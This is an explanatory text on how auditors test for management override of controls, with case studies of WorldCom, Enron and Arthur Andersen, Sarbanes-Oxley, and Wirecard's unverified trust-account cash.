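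Fabrication also makes warning signs less useful. Without it, 270 fraudulent companies and 485 honest ones have something suspicious in their files, so about 36% of the suspicious files come from frauds. With it, only 30 fraudulent companies do, and the share falls to about 6%. An auditor who follows up each suspicious file will then nearly always find an innocent explanation, and may come to expect one.

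When an auditor has a clean file that managers could have fabricated, one test outside the managers' control can help a great deal, while more documents from them will not. Suppose 95% of honest companies and 10% of fraudulent ones would pass such a test. If the company passes, the chance of fraud falls from 2.8% to 0.3%, assuming that the managers' skill at faking the file does not also help them pass the test.

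### The tests auditors cannot skip

The audit risk model lets auditors do less work where they judge the risk to be lower. This works poorly for override, because managers who hide a fraud well also make the company look low-risk. The IAASB therefore leaves only part of the decision to the auditor. It holds that the risk of override varies between companies but exists in all of them.

Auditors must treat management override as a risk of fraud that could affect the accounts as a whole, however low they rate that risk. They must test journal entries, review estimates for bias, examine the business reason for significant unusual transactions, and then decide whether more work is needed. In the US, SAS 99 required the same three kinds of test, but only for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2002, so the requirement came too late for the WorldCom audits.

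### Journal entries

Before choosing which entries to test, the auditor needs evidence that the list is complete, since a manager who supplies the list could delete false entries. One check is to add the listed entries to each account's opening balance and compare the result with the closing balance. Suppose the manufacturer's sales account starts the year at zero and the listed entries add up to $196 million, but the financial statements show sales of $200 million. Either the list is missing $4 million of entries, or somebody changed the figure outside the ledger.

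The auditor can also extract the data directly from the company's system instead of accepting a file from its staff. This gives evidence, though not proof, that the data is complete, and the IAASB requires only evidence. In a group of companies, the requirement covers only the units where the auditor does further testing, so a false entry in another unit could go undetected.

The auditor must select entries from the end of the period, when fraudulent ones are common, and consider whether to test entries from the rest of the year. Typical signs of a false entry listed by the PCAOB include a seldom-used account, a person who does not normally make entries, a round number, and a late entry with little explanation. On 17 July 2001, more than two weeks after the quarter ended, WorldCom's staff made an entry for exactly $560,000,000 without proper support. An auditor with access to the ledger and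 a list of these signs should have picked it out.

For each entry selected, the auditor may need to examine the supporting documents and find out why the company made the entry. The auditor must also ask people involved in financial reporting whether they have noticed anything unusual. At WorldCom, several of these people were already worried and might have said so if asked.

Managers who know the signs can avoid them by using amounts that aren't round, spreading a large sum over many entries, having the usual employee make the entries, and forging the supporting documents. They can also put the fraud through the ordinary sales system. If someone forges an order and a delivery note in March, the system may post the sale automatically, and the entry will look like thousands of genuine ones. Tests aimed at unusual entries are unlikely to find it.

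The auditor can't run these tests if management denies access to the ledger. Under ISA 240, the auditor may treat such obstacles as a sign that managers are hiding fraud, and may raise them with the board. A serious enough obstacle is also a scope limitation.

### Estimates

To check estimates for bias, the auditor compares earlier estimates with what happened. Suppose the manufacturer expected customers to default on $1.8 million two years ago and $2 million last year, but they defaulted on $3 million and $3.5 million. Honest forecasts are often wrong, so one miss proves little, but two large misses that both raised reported profit are a reason to distrust this year's estimate.

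An auditor who finds signs of bias must consider whether they point to fraud and re-examine the company's estimates as a whole, since each may be defensible on its own. Comparing WorldCom's accruals with the bills that later arrived could have raised questions about the accruals it released in 1999 and 2000.

This test works best when outcomes arrive quickly and the company has made similar estimates before. It provides little evidence about, for example, the future cost of repairing a new product. A manager can also set aside too much in good years and release the excess in bad ones, so that the errors seem to cancel out. Or the manager can interfere with the outcome by repeatedly extending the deadline for a customer who will never pay, so that no default appears in the records.

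Even a clear pattern may not show whether a misstated estimate comes from fraud or error, and the IAASB acknowledges that auditors find it difficult to tell the two apart. It also says that the look-back is not meant to second-guess the auditor's earlier judgements if they were reasonable given the information available at the time.

### Unusual transactions

Suppose the manufacturer sells $10 million of machines to a month-old distributor three days before the end of its financial year. The auditor has to ask whether the sale makes business sense or might have been made only to improve the accounts. The PCAOB expected auditors to read the contract, check who had approved it, and find out whether the other party could pay without the company's help.

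A transaction deserves more suspicion if it is needlessly complicated, if the parties reverse it soon after the year ends, or if it lets the company barely meet a target. It also deserves more suspicion if managers care more about how to account for it than about what it does for the business. Enron's dealings with its own partnerships raised questions of this kind.

A secret side agreement can defeat the test. If the distributor has a letter allowing it to return the machines in January, and both companies hide the letter, every document the auditor sees may describe an ordinary sale. The distributor may even confirm the false terms. Managers can also prepare a plausible reason for the deal, or divide it into sales too small to attract attention.

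The test would probably have missed WorldCom's line costs. WorldCom paid real suppliers in the normal course of business, and the fraud was in how its staff recorded the payments.

### Surprise, contrary evidence and signed statements

In August 2001, Andersen told WorldCom how it planned to test capital spending, including projects in construction in progress, which then held the false assets. An employee in financial reporting sent the plan to Myers and the director of property accounting, and offered to have Andersen change anything they objected to. They said they were comfortable with the plan.

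Six days after receiving the plan, the director moved the first quarter's $544 million out of construction in progress. He recorded it as ten completed assets of exactly $54.4 million each, and a colleague later dealt with a small remainder. In September that colleague moved the second quarter's $560 million and divided it among twelve assets. Beresford and colleagues concluded from the timing that staff had moved the money so that Andersen would be less likely to find it.

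For this reason, the IAASB requires auditors to make some of their work unpredictable. They might test an account they would normally skip as too small, visit a warehouse without notice, or change how they choose samples. An unannounced test of WorldCom's completed assets could have found ten with identical values.

Auditors decide how much to vary their work, so a small change each year may be enough to comply. Surprise is also hard to achieve in practice because auditors often need the company's staff to open a building or provide data, and managers may be able to use even a short delay.

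Auditors must also not design tests that favour evidence supporting management's account or leave out evidence that might contradict that account. In 2000, WorldCom employees in the UK told Andersen's UK team that managers in the US had ordered them to release $33.6 million of accruals, although the employees thought the accruals were already too low. The UK team told Andersen's US team, which apparently accepted senior management's explanation. An auditor looking for contrary evidence could have compared the accruals with the bills.

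Even a fair search will fail if managers control everything the auditor can reach. The IAASB suggests seeking evidence from outside the company and talking to people who do not work in finance. It warns that questioning managers may reveal fraud by employees but is unlikely to reveal fraud by the managers. In-house lawyers, operating staff and the person who handles complaints may be more helpful, if they know about the fraud and dare to tell the auditor.

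Near the end of the audit, management signs a written representation, a statement to the auditor that certain facts are true. Managers must state that they have fulfilled their responsibility for controls against fraud and have told the auditor what they know of any fraud or suspected fraud that could affect the accounts. What they disclose must include allegations from employees, former employees, analysts and regulators.

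Having to sign the letter can prompt an honest manager to mention a complaint that nobody had passed on. A manager who is willing to mislead by staying silent might hesitate to sign a specific lie. But one who has forged invoices can also sign a false letter. The IAASB does not accept written representations as sufficient evidence on their own.

If the auditor catches a senior manager in a fraud, even a small one, the auditor has to reassess the rest of the evidence. Suppose the finance director has falsified $3,000 of expenses. The amount is trivial beside $200 million of sales, but the director also signed the representations and has authority over the people who prepared the ledger, so the representations and the ledger may be less reliable than the auditor had assumed. The auditor must also tell the board or audit committee about the fraud.

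### What the 2025 revision changed

The IAASB's revised standard applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2026, so for companies that use the calendar year, the first audits under it will cover 2027. It does not apply to audits under PCAOB or AICPA standards.

The old international standard referred to auditors' beliefs about management's honesty to prompt them to set those beliefs aside, even if they had found the managers honest in the past. The PCAOB likewise told auditors to recognise that fraud was possible regardless of their past experience with the company. The new international standard requires scepticism throughout the audit but does not mention past experience.

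The IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2025), written by the board's staff, explains that such references could distract auditors from the current audit. The board wanted auditors to approach each audit with "a fresh pair of eyes". Some commenters on the draft asked the board to restore the reminder because it explicitly told auditors to disregard what they already believed. Under either wording, an auditor must look for fraud even if management has been honest for ten years. But an auditor who has worked with the same finance director for that long will have an opinion of that person, and leaving out the reminder may not make that opinion easier to ignore.

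The IAASB also deleted a sentence that let auditors accept documents as genuine unless they had reason to believe otherwise. Accounting firms worried that the deletion would seem to expand their duty to check authenticity. Regulators wanted the same idea deleted from ISA 200, but the board left that to a separate project. Auditors still have no duty to search for forgeries, so an auditor who sees nothing wrong with a forged invoice may treat it much as before.

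The IAASB rejected two larger changes. Some commenters wanted auditors to adopt a "suspicious mindset", but the board did not want to blur the difference between an ordinary audit and a forensic investigation. Others wanted the board to state that auditors are not responsible for detecting fraud. It refused because finding material misstatements caused by fraud is part of obtaining reasonable assurance.

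The rule against favouring management's evidence is new, as is a requirement to learn how the company's whistleblower programme works, if it has one, and how the company responds to allegations. At WorldCom, investigators learned of only two complaints to the human resources department about unethical accounting. The company acted on neither, and both employees who complained left soon afterwards. By asking about such complaints, an auditor may get evidence that doesn't depend on the finance department, though managers can still discourage people from complaining.

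Investors will see more about fraud in the auditor's report. Auditors of listed companies already describe "key audit matters", the most significant issues in the audit. They will now have to consider fraud specifically when choosing these matters, and use a subheading to identify any that relate to fraud. The IAASB expects that the auditor of a listed company will almost always have at least one fraud-related matter to report. Such a matter may describe a risk that took a lot of audit work, and does not necessarily mean that the auditor found fraud.

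The draft would also have required auditors to state when they had no such matters to report. The IAASB dropped this requirement partly because it could widen the expectations gap if readers took the statement as a promise of more than reasonable assurance. Commenters warned that auditors would fill the new passages with standard wording, as some in the Netherlands had already done under a similar national rule. The board removed a sentence that might have led auditors to list override as a key matter in every report.

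## Enron and the auditor who depended on the client

WorldCom's staff denied Arthur Andersen access to the ledger. At Enron, an energy company in Houston, however, Andersen saw many of the deals that later ruined the company, helped design some of them and approved the accounting.

Enron began with pipelines and power plants, then built a large business trading energy contracts. It needed a lot of credit to settle its trades each day, so its managers wanted to show credit rating agencies low debt and steady profits. It was the seventh-largest listed company in the US when it filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001.

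Most of the evidence comes from three investigations. Powers, Troubh and Winokur (2002) wrote *Report of Investigation* for Enron's own board. Andersen and several of the main participants refused to answer most of the investigators' questions. Winokur had been a director during the events, so he took no part in judging the board. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations used subpoenas to obtain documents for *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002). Batson, the examiner in Enron's bankruptcy, used sworn statements from Andersen's staff in *Final Report of Neal Batson, Court-Appointed Examiner* (2003). His findings, which are not verdicts, describe what a court could conclude from the evidence.

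### A hedge made of Enron's own shares

In March 1998 Enron paid $10 million for 5.4 million shares in Rhythms NetConnections, an internet provider. Rhythms went public in April 1999, and by May the stake was worth about $300 million. Enron had agreed not to sell before the end of 1999. Because it carried the shares at market price, it had already recorded the gain as profit and would have to record any fall as a loss.

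A company in this position would normally hedge, which means paying an outside party to take on the risk. Powers and colleagues thought a commercial hedge for such a large stake in one volatile stock would have been virtually impossible or far too expensive. Andrew Fastow, Enron's chief financial officer, offered to supply the outside party, a partnership called LJM1 that he would run with $1 million of his own money and $15 million from two investors.

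The deal closed on 30 June 1999 and worked like this:

1. Enron gave LJM1 3.4 million of its own shares. They had a market value of $276 million, but LJM1 could not sell most of them for four years, so the parties valued them at about $168 million.
2. LJM1 gave Enron a promise to pay $64 million.
3. LJM1 passed 1.6 million of the shares and $3.75 million in cash to a new entity called Swap Sub.
4. Swap Sub gave Enron a put option, which is a right to sell at a fixed price. Enron could make Swap Sub buy its Rhythms shares for $56 each in June 2004. The parties valued the option at $104 million, which together with the $64 million matched the value of the Enron shares.

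When Rhythms' share price fell, the option gained value, and Enron recorded a gain to set against its loss. It recognised $95 million of after-tax income from the arrangement in 1999.

But Enron had not passed the risk to anybody. If Rhythms had become worthless, Swap Sub would have owed about $302 million, and it had started with about $84 million, nearly all in Enron shares. Enron was in effect insuring itself with its own stock, and if that stock fell at the same time as Rhythms, Swap Sub could not pay. Vincent Kaminski, who led Enron's research group, said he had advised against the deal in 1999, partly for this reason. In early 2000 his analysts put the chance that Swap Sub would default at 68%.

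### Why Swap Sub belonged in Enron's accounts

Companies must normally consolidate the entities they control, which means adding those entities' figures to their own. If Enron had consolidated Swap Sub, an equal loss at Swap Sub would have cancelled out Enron's gain on the option.

The rules of the time made an exception for a "special purpose entity", one set up for a narrow task such as holding an asset. A company could leave such an entity out of its consolidated accounts if an independent owner controlled it and had invested an amount equal to at least 3% of the entity's assets. That investment had to stay at risk throughout.

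Swap Sub failed the 3% test on its first day because it had about $84 million of assets and owed Enron an option valued at $104 million. Andersen's chief executive told Congress in December 2001 that the firm's team had misapplied the test. Powers and colleagues found that at least some of the calculations in Andersen's files used the full market price of the Enron shares and ignored the ban on selling them. At that price, the shares Swap Sub held would have been worth about $130 million, giving it an apparent surplus of about $30 million.

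Enron sold its Rhythms shares in 2000 and cancelled the hedge. It gave up an option then worth $207 million and paid about $27 million in cash. In return it got back Enron shares that its accountants valued at $234 million, again ignoring the restriction. Powers and colleagues put the shares' value at about $161 million, so Enron lost more than $70 million on the exchange. Fastow had told the board that he would receive none of the value of Enron's stock. His family foundation put $25,000 into a partnership with a share in the cancellation, and about two months later the foundation had received $4.5 million.

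Fastow's second and much larger partnership, LJM2, also bought assets. In the second half of 1999, shortly before each quarter closed, Enron sold stakes in seven assets to the two partnerships. The sales took the assets off Enron's balance sheet and in some cases produced a profit. Enron later bought five of them back, some within months. The partnerships made money on every one, including assets that seemed to have lost value. Powers and colleagues found some evidence that in three cases Enron had promised in advance to protect the partnerships from loss, which would make those sales closer to loans. They accepted that some of the repurchases might have innocent explanations.

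LJM2 supplied the outside money for four more hedging vehicles, the Raptors, which again relied on Enron's stock. They produced more than 80% of the pre-tax profit that Enron reported for the second half of 2000. Then Enron's shares and the hedged investments fell together. Enron closed the Raptors in September 2001, and on 16 October it announced a $544 million after-tax loss and a $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity.

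### The board's permission

Enron's code of conduct barred employees from holding a stake in any business that dealt with the company, unless the chief executive decided that the stake would not harm Enron. Kenneth Lay, the chief executive, made that decision for Fastow and asked the board to ratify it.

The directors met by telephone on 28 June 1999, two days before the end of the quarter. In one hour they approved LJM1 and the Rhythms deal, along with a stock split, a new corporate jet and an investment in a power plant in the Middle East. Seven weeks later, after the deal had closed, the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers gave its opinion that the exchange was fair to Enron. The board ratified two more waivers for Fastow, in October 1999 and October 2000.

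The directors told the Senate subcommittee that the conflict of interest had not troubled them because the company had controls to contain it. By late 2000 the list was long:

| Control | How it worked |
|---|---|
| The chief accounting officer and chief risk officer approve every LJM deal | Both reviewed deals, but neither checked whether the terms as a whole were fair to Enron |
| Jeffrey Skilling, the president, approves every deal | Skilling testified that nobody had required him to; an Enron lawyer tried several times to get his signature and failed |
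| Staff complete approval forms, with a checklist on fair pricing | Some deals had no form, some forms lacked signatures, and some deals closed before the paperwork was done |
| The audit committee reviews the deals each year | In 2000 it spent up to 30 minutes on one page that listed eight deals, and it never asked for an approval form |
| Directors review what Fastow earns from LJM | Nobody asked him for the amount until October 2001; he had made at least $30 million |

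An auditor who read only the board's papers would have found a waiver, a set of rules and an annual review, all properly minuted. The gaps were in the forms for individual deals. Even complete forms would not have shown part of the problem, because in at least 13 deals Enron's negotiators and LJM's negotiators both reported to Fastow. He sometimes pressed Enron's side to accept worse terms.

The directors denied any blame and said that management and Andersen had concealed the problems. They were right on some points. Managers apparently did not tell them that Enron had propped up the Raptors with more than $800 million of additional stock contracts in March 2001. But the Senate subcommittee found that the directors had known about and authorised much of what went wrong. An override usually depends on hiding what is happening from the board. Fastow had the board's permission to act on both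 sides of the transactions, so he needed to hide only how much he was making from them.

### Chewco and the restatement

Enron's largest correction came from an older partnership, Chewco. In 1997 Enron wanted to buy out the California public employees' pension fund, its partner in a joint venture called JEDI. Without a new partner, Enron would have had to consolidate JEDI and show JEDI's debt. Michael Kopper, who worked for Fastow, formed Chewco to buy the pension fund's interest for $383 million. Powers and colleagues found no evidence that Lay or the board had given the approval of Kopper's role that the code of conduct required.

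No outside investor would put up the necessary 3%. Barclays Bank instead advanced $11.4 million under documents that let the bank treat the money as a loan while Enron treated it as an investment. This was not unusual at the time, but Barclays also demanded $6.6 million in cash as security. Money that a lender can recover from a cash deposit is not at risk, so Chewco fell short of the 3%, and Enron should have included both Chewco and JEDI in its accounts from November 1997.

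On 8 November 2001 Enron announced that it would consolidate Chewco, JEDI and Swap Sub for past years:

| Year | Net income first reported | Reduction | Net income after the reduction | Debt added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | $105 million | $28 million | $77 million | $711 million |
| 1998 | $703 million | $133 million | $570 million | $561 million |
| 1999 | $893 million | $248 million | $645 million | $685 million |
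| 2000 | $979 million | $99 million | $880 million | $628 million |

The profit reductions add up to $508 million, of which Chewco and JEDI account for $405 million and Swap Sub for the rest. All the added debt came from Chewco and JEDI. It was largely the same borrowing carried from year to year, so summing the last column would count much of it more than once.

These corrections covered only a small part of the problem. Batson attributed nearly all of Enron's $979 million of net income for 2000 to six accounting techniques, all of which Andersen had helped implement. The techniques had also kept about $8.6 billion of debt off the balance sheet.

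### What Enron hid from Andersen

Andersen said Enron had deceived it, and there is good evidence that this was partly true. Andersen's accountants told Batson that Enron's officers had made side agreements guaranteeing that investors would get back money that was supposed to be at risk. The accountants said they would not have approved the accounting if they had known about these agreements.

The Chewco case is less clear. Andersen's chief executive testified that the firm knew a large bank had supplied the $11.4 million but did not know about the cash security. After the Powers report appeared, a spokesman repeated the complaint and called the report "extremely self-serving", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*. However, Andersen's files show that it had traced a $16.6 million payment from JEDI to Chewco, which was the source of the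 cash security. Powers and colleagues could not determine whether Andersen would, or should, have discovered the security by following the money further.

Batson thought a court could go further and find that Andersen had overlooked obvious risks of this kind of deception and should have planned its audit to detect it. Andersen called his allegations "categorically untrue", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Enron Examiner Says Lay Is Liable*.

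### What Andersen knew and accepted

Andersen knew about Fastow's conflict of interest. In May 1999 Benjamin Neuhausen, one of the firm's accounting specialists, wrote to David Duncan, the partner in charge of the Enron audit, that a venture managed by the finance chief was a terrible idea with "conflicts galore". Duncan agreed, but replied that Andersen would insist on approval from the chief executive and the board, and Fastow had already accepted this condition. Andersen had objected to the venture but asked only for formal approval, which the board gave in an hour.

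Andersen rated Enron a "maximum" risk in both 1999 and 2000, as it did WorldCom. Its 2000 analysis of Enron listed "form over substance transactions" among the reasons. Andersen also gave Enron's audit committee some warning at a meeting in February 1999, where it rated several of the company's accounting practices as high risk. Duncan's notes say that many of them "push limits", and his colleague Thomas Bauer confirmed through a lawyer that the committee had heard this. The committee's chairman, Robert Jaedicke, did not remember the phrase, and said that Andersen usually expressed comfort with the transactions when directors asked about them.

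On 5 February 2001, 14 senior Andersen partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. According to an email written the next day, they discussed Fastow's conflict of interest, how much he earned from LJM, and how much of Enron's income came from deals with LJM. They described some of Enron's profits from revaluing its contracts as "intelligent gambling". They decided to keep Enron because Andersen seemed to have the right people and processes to manage the risk.

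Duncan's team wrote in a slide for the audit committee that Enron's structured transactions often required "extreme" judgement. When the committee saw the slide a week later, the word had been changed to "significant". Andersen had also calculated how much the LJM deals and other techniques contributed to Enron's results, but did not give the committee those figures. Duncan told the directors that Andersen would issue a clean opinion.

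Carl Bass belonged to the Professional Standards Group, which advised Andersen's auditors on difficult accounting questions. He began objecting to Enron's practices in 1999, according to the Los Angeles Times in *Auditor Complained About Enron in 1999*. One dispute concerned a $50 million gain that Enron wanted to record on a video venture with Blockbuster. Another concerned the Raptors. According to Fox News in *Andersen Partner Duncan Pushed the Rules*, Neuhausen testified that Bass and a colleague had rejected a plan to use the healthier Raptors to cover the others' losses, and that Duncan's team disregarded their advice.

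Enron complained about Bass, and in March 2001 Andersen took him off Enron matters. One executive's handwritten note, quoted in Fox News' *Andersen Whistleblower Was Removed*, reads "Client sees need to replace Carl". Enron's directors said nobody had told them. The Texas licensing board later revoked Bass's and Bauer's accounting licences over the Enron audits. The Associated Press reported in *Accountants, Texas Board Still at Odds Over Enron* that nearly a decade after the collapse, the two men were still fighting the decision and many accountants regarded Bass as a hero.

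Andersen had a lot to lose by annoying Enron. The Senate subcommittee put Andersen's fees from Enron for 2000 at about $52 million, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Batson's total is lower, at $47.9 million. By Andersen's account, Enron was its largest client "by a wide margin" in 1999. At least 86 Andersen accountants had left to work for Enron since 1989.

The usual concern about consulting is that an auditor will go easy on the accounts to protect a more profitable contract. At Enron, the consulting and the audit were harder to separate. Andersen charged $5.7 million for its work on the LJM and Chewco transactions alone. An auditor who challenged those structures would have been challenging colleagues whose advice Enron had already paid for. Some directors saw this as an advantage because it let Andersen work through the accounting before a deal was done.

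None of the documents proves that Andersen decided any particular question because of fees. A firm of Andersen's size also had good reason to fear a scandal more than losing one client. But a partner whose career depends on one account may weigh those risks differently, and at Andersen that partner's team could overrule the specialists.

### The shredding case

As Enron's troubles became public in 2001, Andersen told its employees to destroy documents under its retention policy. The firm knew that an SEC investigation was imminent, according to SCOTUSblog's *Decision in Arthur Andersen v. United States*. In June 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of corruptly persuading its staff to destroy or withhold documents. The jurors apparently relied less on the shredding than on an Andersen lawyer's request that a partner remove her name from a memo.

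On 31 May 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States*. The trial judge's instructions "failed to convey the requisite consciousness of wrongdoing" (quoted by eDiscovery Law), so the jury could have convicted Andersen without finding that it knew it was doing wrong. The Court did not find Andersen innocent, and the case did not concern the quality of its audits.

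The ruling came too late to save the firm. Its clients had left after the indictment, and it had shrunk from 28,000 US employees to a skeleton staff, as Greenhouse reported in *Justices Reject Auditor Verdict in Enron Scandal*. Its collapse left four large firms to audit most of the world's biggest companies. Since then, prosecutors have had to consider whether the market could withstand losing another.

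### What Sarbanes-Oxley changed

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, a month after WorldCom announced that its accounts were false too. Most of the act's auditing provisions address a specific failure at Enron or WorldCom.

To keep auditors from checking their own work, the Act bans them from selling certain services to the companies they audit. These include bookkeeping, valuations, designing financial systems and running the internal audit, as Andersen did for Enron. They do not include advice on how to account for a planned deal, so the ban would have covered only part of Andersen's work on LJM. The audit committee must approve in advance any service that is not banned.

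The lead partner and the reviewing partner must hand over a client after five years. This rule would have done little at Enron, because Duncan took over in 1997 and could have stayed for the audits of 1997 to 2001. His predecessor had become head of Andersen's Houston office and still attended the audit committee's meetings. A related rule makes an audit firm wait a year before auditing a company whose chief executive or senior finance officer came from the firm's audit team.

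The audit committee now has to appoint, pay and oversee the auditor, and its members may not take consulting fees from the company. Enron had been paying John Wakeham, a member of its audit committee, $6,000 a month as a consultant. The change gives directors more authority but doesn't ensure that they use it. Enron's audit committee members could have phoned Andersen at any time, but none of those the Senate subcommittee interviewed had ever done so about Enron outside an official meeting.

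Chief executives and finance chiefs must personally certify the accounts, and they face prison if they knowingly certify false ones. This makes it harder for someone in Skilling's position to say he was not required to look. But as evidence, the certification has the same weakness as the written representations managers sign for auditors, since at Enron Fastow would have signed it as finance chief.

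Section 404 of the Act requires management to assess financial controls every year and, at larger companies, requires the auditor to give a separate opinion on them. An auditor testing a sample of LJM deals would have found the missing forms and signatures. But Andersen was already reporting on Enron's internal controls, for a fee, before the Act required such reports.

The Act also protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud, and it requires audit committees to provide a confidential way to complain about the accounts. In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, an Enron employee, wrote to Lay that the Raptors might become an accounting scandal. Directors said that management had not told them what she wrote about the Raptors. A direct channel to the audit committee would have let her warning bypass management, though by August most of the damage had been done.

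The Act also addressed the shredding by creating a new crime of destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation, including one that has not yet begun. In 2003 the Financial Accounting Standards Board replaced the 3% test with one based mainly on who would bear most of an entity's losses. Under the new test, Enron could hardly have left out of its accounts an entity that was to cover Enron's losses with Enron's shares.

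### An inspector for the auditors

Before 2002, the large accounting firms reviewed one another. Deloitte reviewed Andersen in late 2001 and looked closely at its Houston office, but did not cover the Enron audit. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act replaced this system with inspections by the PCAOB. Its inspectors visit firms every year if they have more than 100 listed clients, and at least every three years if they have fewer. The inspectors choose which audits to examine and read the auditor's files. No more than two of the board's five members may be accountants. Its money comes from a compulsory fee on listed companies and broker-dealers, not directly from the firms it inspects.

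*SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reviewed more than 120 studies of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and found that financial reporting seemed to have improved. The evidence that the Act caused the improvement was weak, partly because it applied to nearly every listed company at once, leaving few unaffected companies for comparison. Its direct costs were substantial and burdened small companies most, though they had fallen over time. Research on whether the Act discouraged companies from taking risks or going public was inconclusive. Since passing the Act, Congress has exempted the smallest listed companies, and many newly listed ones, from needing an auditor's opinion on their controls.

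The most persistent objection is that the client still pays the auditor. Letting the audit committee, rather than managers, choose the auditor helps only if the committee wants one who will challenge management. At the Senate hearing, Senator Susan Collins asked Jaedicke whether he had ever known an auditor to admit to being too close to management. He answered that "they would not last very long if they did that". Some critics would have a stock exchange, an insurer or a regulator choose the auditor and collect the fee. The PCAOB's funding shows that a compulsory levy can work, because companies cannot withhold their share when they dislike an inspector's findings. But choosing auditors for thousands of companies would be a much larger job than collecting a levy, and whoever did it could choose badly or come under pressure.

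The PCAOB's position has become less secure. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it and give its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped the proposal. The board's chair, Erica Williams, left that July. In early 2026 the SEC appointed a new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, a former partner at the accounting firm EY, and three other new members. It also approved a 2026 budget of about $362 million, roughly 9% less than the year before. The board kept its powers and was still expanding its enforcement division in November. But the SEC approves the board's budget and can remove its members at will, so a new administration can quickly change how hard the board presses audit firms.

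Its inspectors reported serious deficiencies in 39% of the audits they examined in 2024, compared with 46% in 2023. At the four largest firms the rate fell from 26% to 20%. Such a deficiency means the auditor gave an opinion without enough evidence to support it, though the accounts may still have been right. Inspectors also pick many audits because they look risky, so the rates do not describe audits in general. Inspectors usually arrive after investors have received the opinion. An inspector reading the Enron file in 2001 might have found the advice from Bass that Duncan's team had overruled, but would have been much less likely to find a side agreement that Enron had kept out of the file.

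## How Wirecard's missing cash passed its audits

A bank's reply to an auditor asking about a company's cash is strong evidence because the company did not write it, but only if the auditor controls both the request and the reply. In June 2020 the German payments company Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion of its reported cash probably did not exist. For years its auditor, EY, had received letters confirming large balances, but they came from an outside trustee working for Wirecard rather than from the bank where the trustee supposedly kept the money.

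### How a client can interfere with a confirmation

Suppose the manufacturer's account really holds $4 million, and the finance director wants the auditor to believe it holds $40 million. The director has a chance to interfere at every step:

| Step | What the director can do | What the auditor can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing whom to ask | Name an accomplice, or give an address at a website that imitates the bank's | Find the right department through the bank's own published details |
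| Getting permission | Delay the signed consent that the bank needs before it can discuss the account | Treat a long delay as a warning and, if it continues, as a scope limitation |
| Sending the request | Offer to pass it on, then change it or throw it away | Send it directly |
| Answering | Bribe or mislead a branch employee into confirming $40 million | Ask a central department, and telephone it to check who wrote the reply |
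| Returning the reply | Collect it and hand over an altered scan | Accept it only from the bank |

ISA 505, the international standard on external confirmations, gives the auditor much the same control over the exchange as the American rules do. If management refuses to let the auditor write to the bank, the auditor must ask why and consider whether the refusal suggests fraud.

These precautions protect the message, but they do not help if the respondent lies. A bribed branch employee can send a false confirmation directly to the auditor from a genuine address. Such collusion is a recognised limit of auditing, but the auditor can make it harder by asking people the director did not choose and probably does not know. Staff in a bank's central department usually have no dealings with the client and can look up the balance in the bank's own system.

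A trustee between the company and its bank gives the director another chance to deceive the auditor. If a law firm holds the $40 million on the manufacturer's behalf, the auditor can ask either the law firm or the bank to confirm it. The bank may refuse to discuss the account without the consent of the law firm, which is the account holder. Asking the law firm is much easier, but its letter proves only that someone there was willing to sign it.

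### Profits that stayed with a trustee

Wirecard processed card payments for shops and websites. In countries where it had no licence of its own, it said it sent customers to partner companies that processed the payments, an arrangement it called third-party acquiring. BTW Media points out that each extra party made it more important to verify the whole chain, though the arrangement was not in itself proof of misconduct.

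Most of what outsiders know about how Wirecard recorded this business comes from KPMG's *Report concerning the independent special investigation* (2020), which Wirecard's supervisory board commissioned. If a customer paid €3 in fees on a €100 sale and the partner kept €1 as commission, Wirecard would record €3 of revenue, €1 of costs and €2 owed by the partner.

Under an ordinary arrangement, the partner would then pay the €2 into Wirecard's bank account, where an auditor could see it arrive. But Wirecard had promised to cover the partners' losses from refunds and card-network penalties, and it backed this promise with cash deposits in trust accounts. The partners mostly settled their debts to Wirecard by paying into those accounts. Wirecard could therefore report growing profits and cash without the money reaching an account it controlled.

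For 2016 to 2018, Wirecard's ledger showed about €1 billion of payments from the partners into trust accounts and only €85 million into accounts at Wirecard's own bank. KPMG checked the €85 million against bank statements but could not do the same for the trust account payments, which made up 92% of the total.

The way Wirecard recorded the trust accounts made the problem worse. Every quarter the trustee sent a letter giving a single balance for each Wirecard company, and Wirecard's accountants adjusted the ledger to match rather than entering each payment as it arrived. KPMG found no difference between the ledger and the balances the trustee had confirmed to EY, but it could hardly have found one, since both sets of figures came from the trustee.

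### What EY accepted

EY gave Wirecard clean opinions for almost a decade. For 2016, 2017 and 2018, its evidence for the trust accounts was letters from the trustee. The Financial Times reported in June 2020 that for more than three years EY had not requested account information from the Singapore bank that supposedly held the money.

An auditor relying on a trustee needs some reason to trust it. Wirecard's trustee was outside the company, which may have made its letters look like good evidence. But when KPMG asked Wirecard for any assessment of the trustee's reliability, finances or possible conflicts of interest, it received none. Wirecard did not have the trustee's annual accounts either.

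Matching letters from the same trustee year after year should not have made EY much more confident that the money existed. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that a given respondent is willing to lie for the client. If three unconnected respondents confirm the money, the chance that all three are lying is 0.1%, but if one respondent confirms it three years in a row, the chance is still 10%. A trustee who lied in the first year has every reason to lie in the next two.

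The Bundestag, Germany's parliament, set up an inquiry into the scandal and appointed Martin Wambach of the accounting firm Rödl & Partner as its special investigator. His team reviewed 90 gigabytes of EY's data, including working papers and 40,000 emails, according to The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report*. Wambach found serious shortcomings in the audits of 2014 to 2016. EY had relied on Wirecard's executives for answers to key questions. In an addendum on the 2018 audit, he argued that the data EY used was not detailed enough to check individual transactions.

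### What outsiders had reported

Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, had been questioning Wirecard's business since at least 2015. That November, J Capital Research doubted the size of Wirecard's operations in Asia. In February 2016, an anonymous group called Zatarra accused people at Wirecard of crimes including money laundering. Wirecard could answer that its critics would make money if investors panicked.

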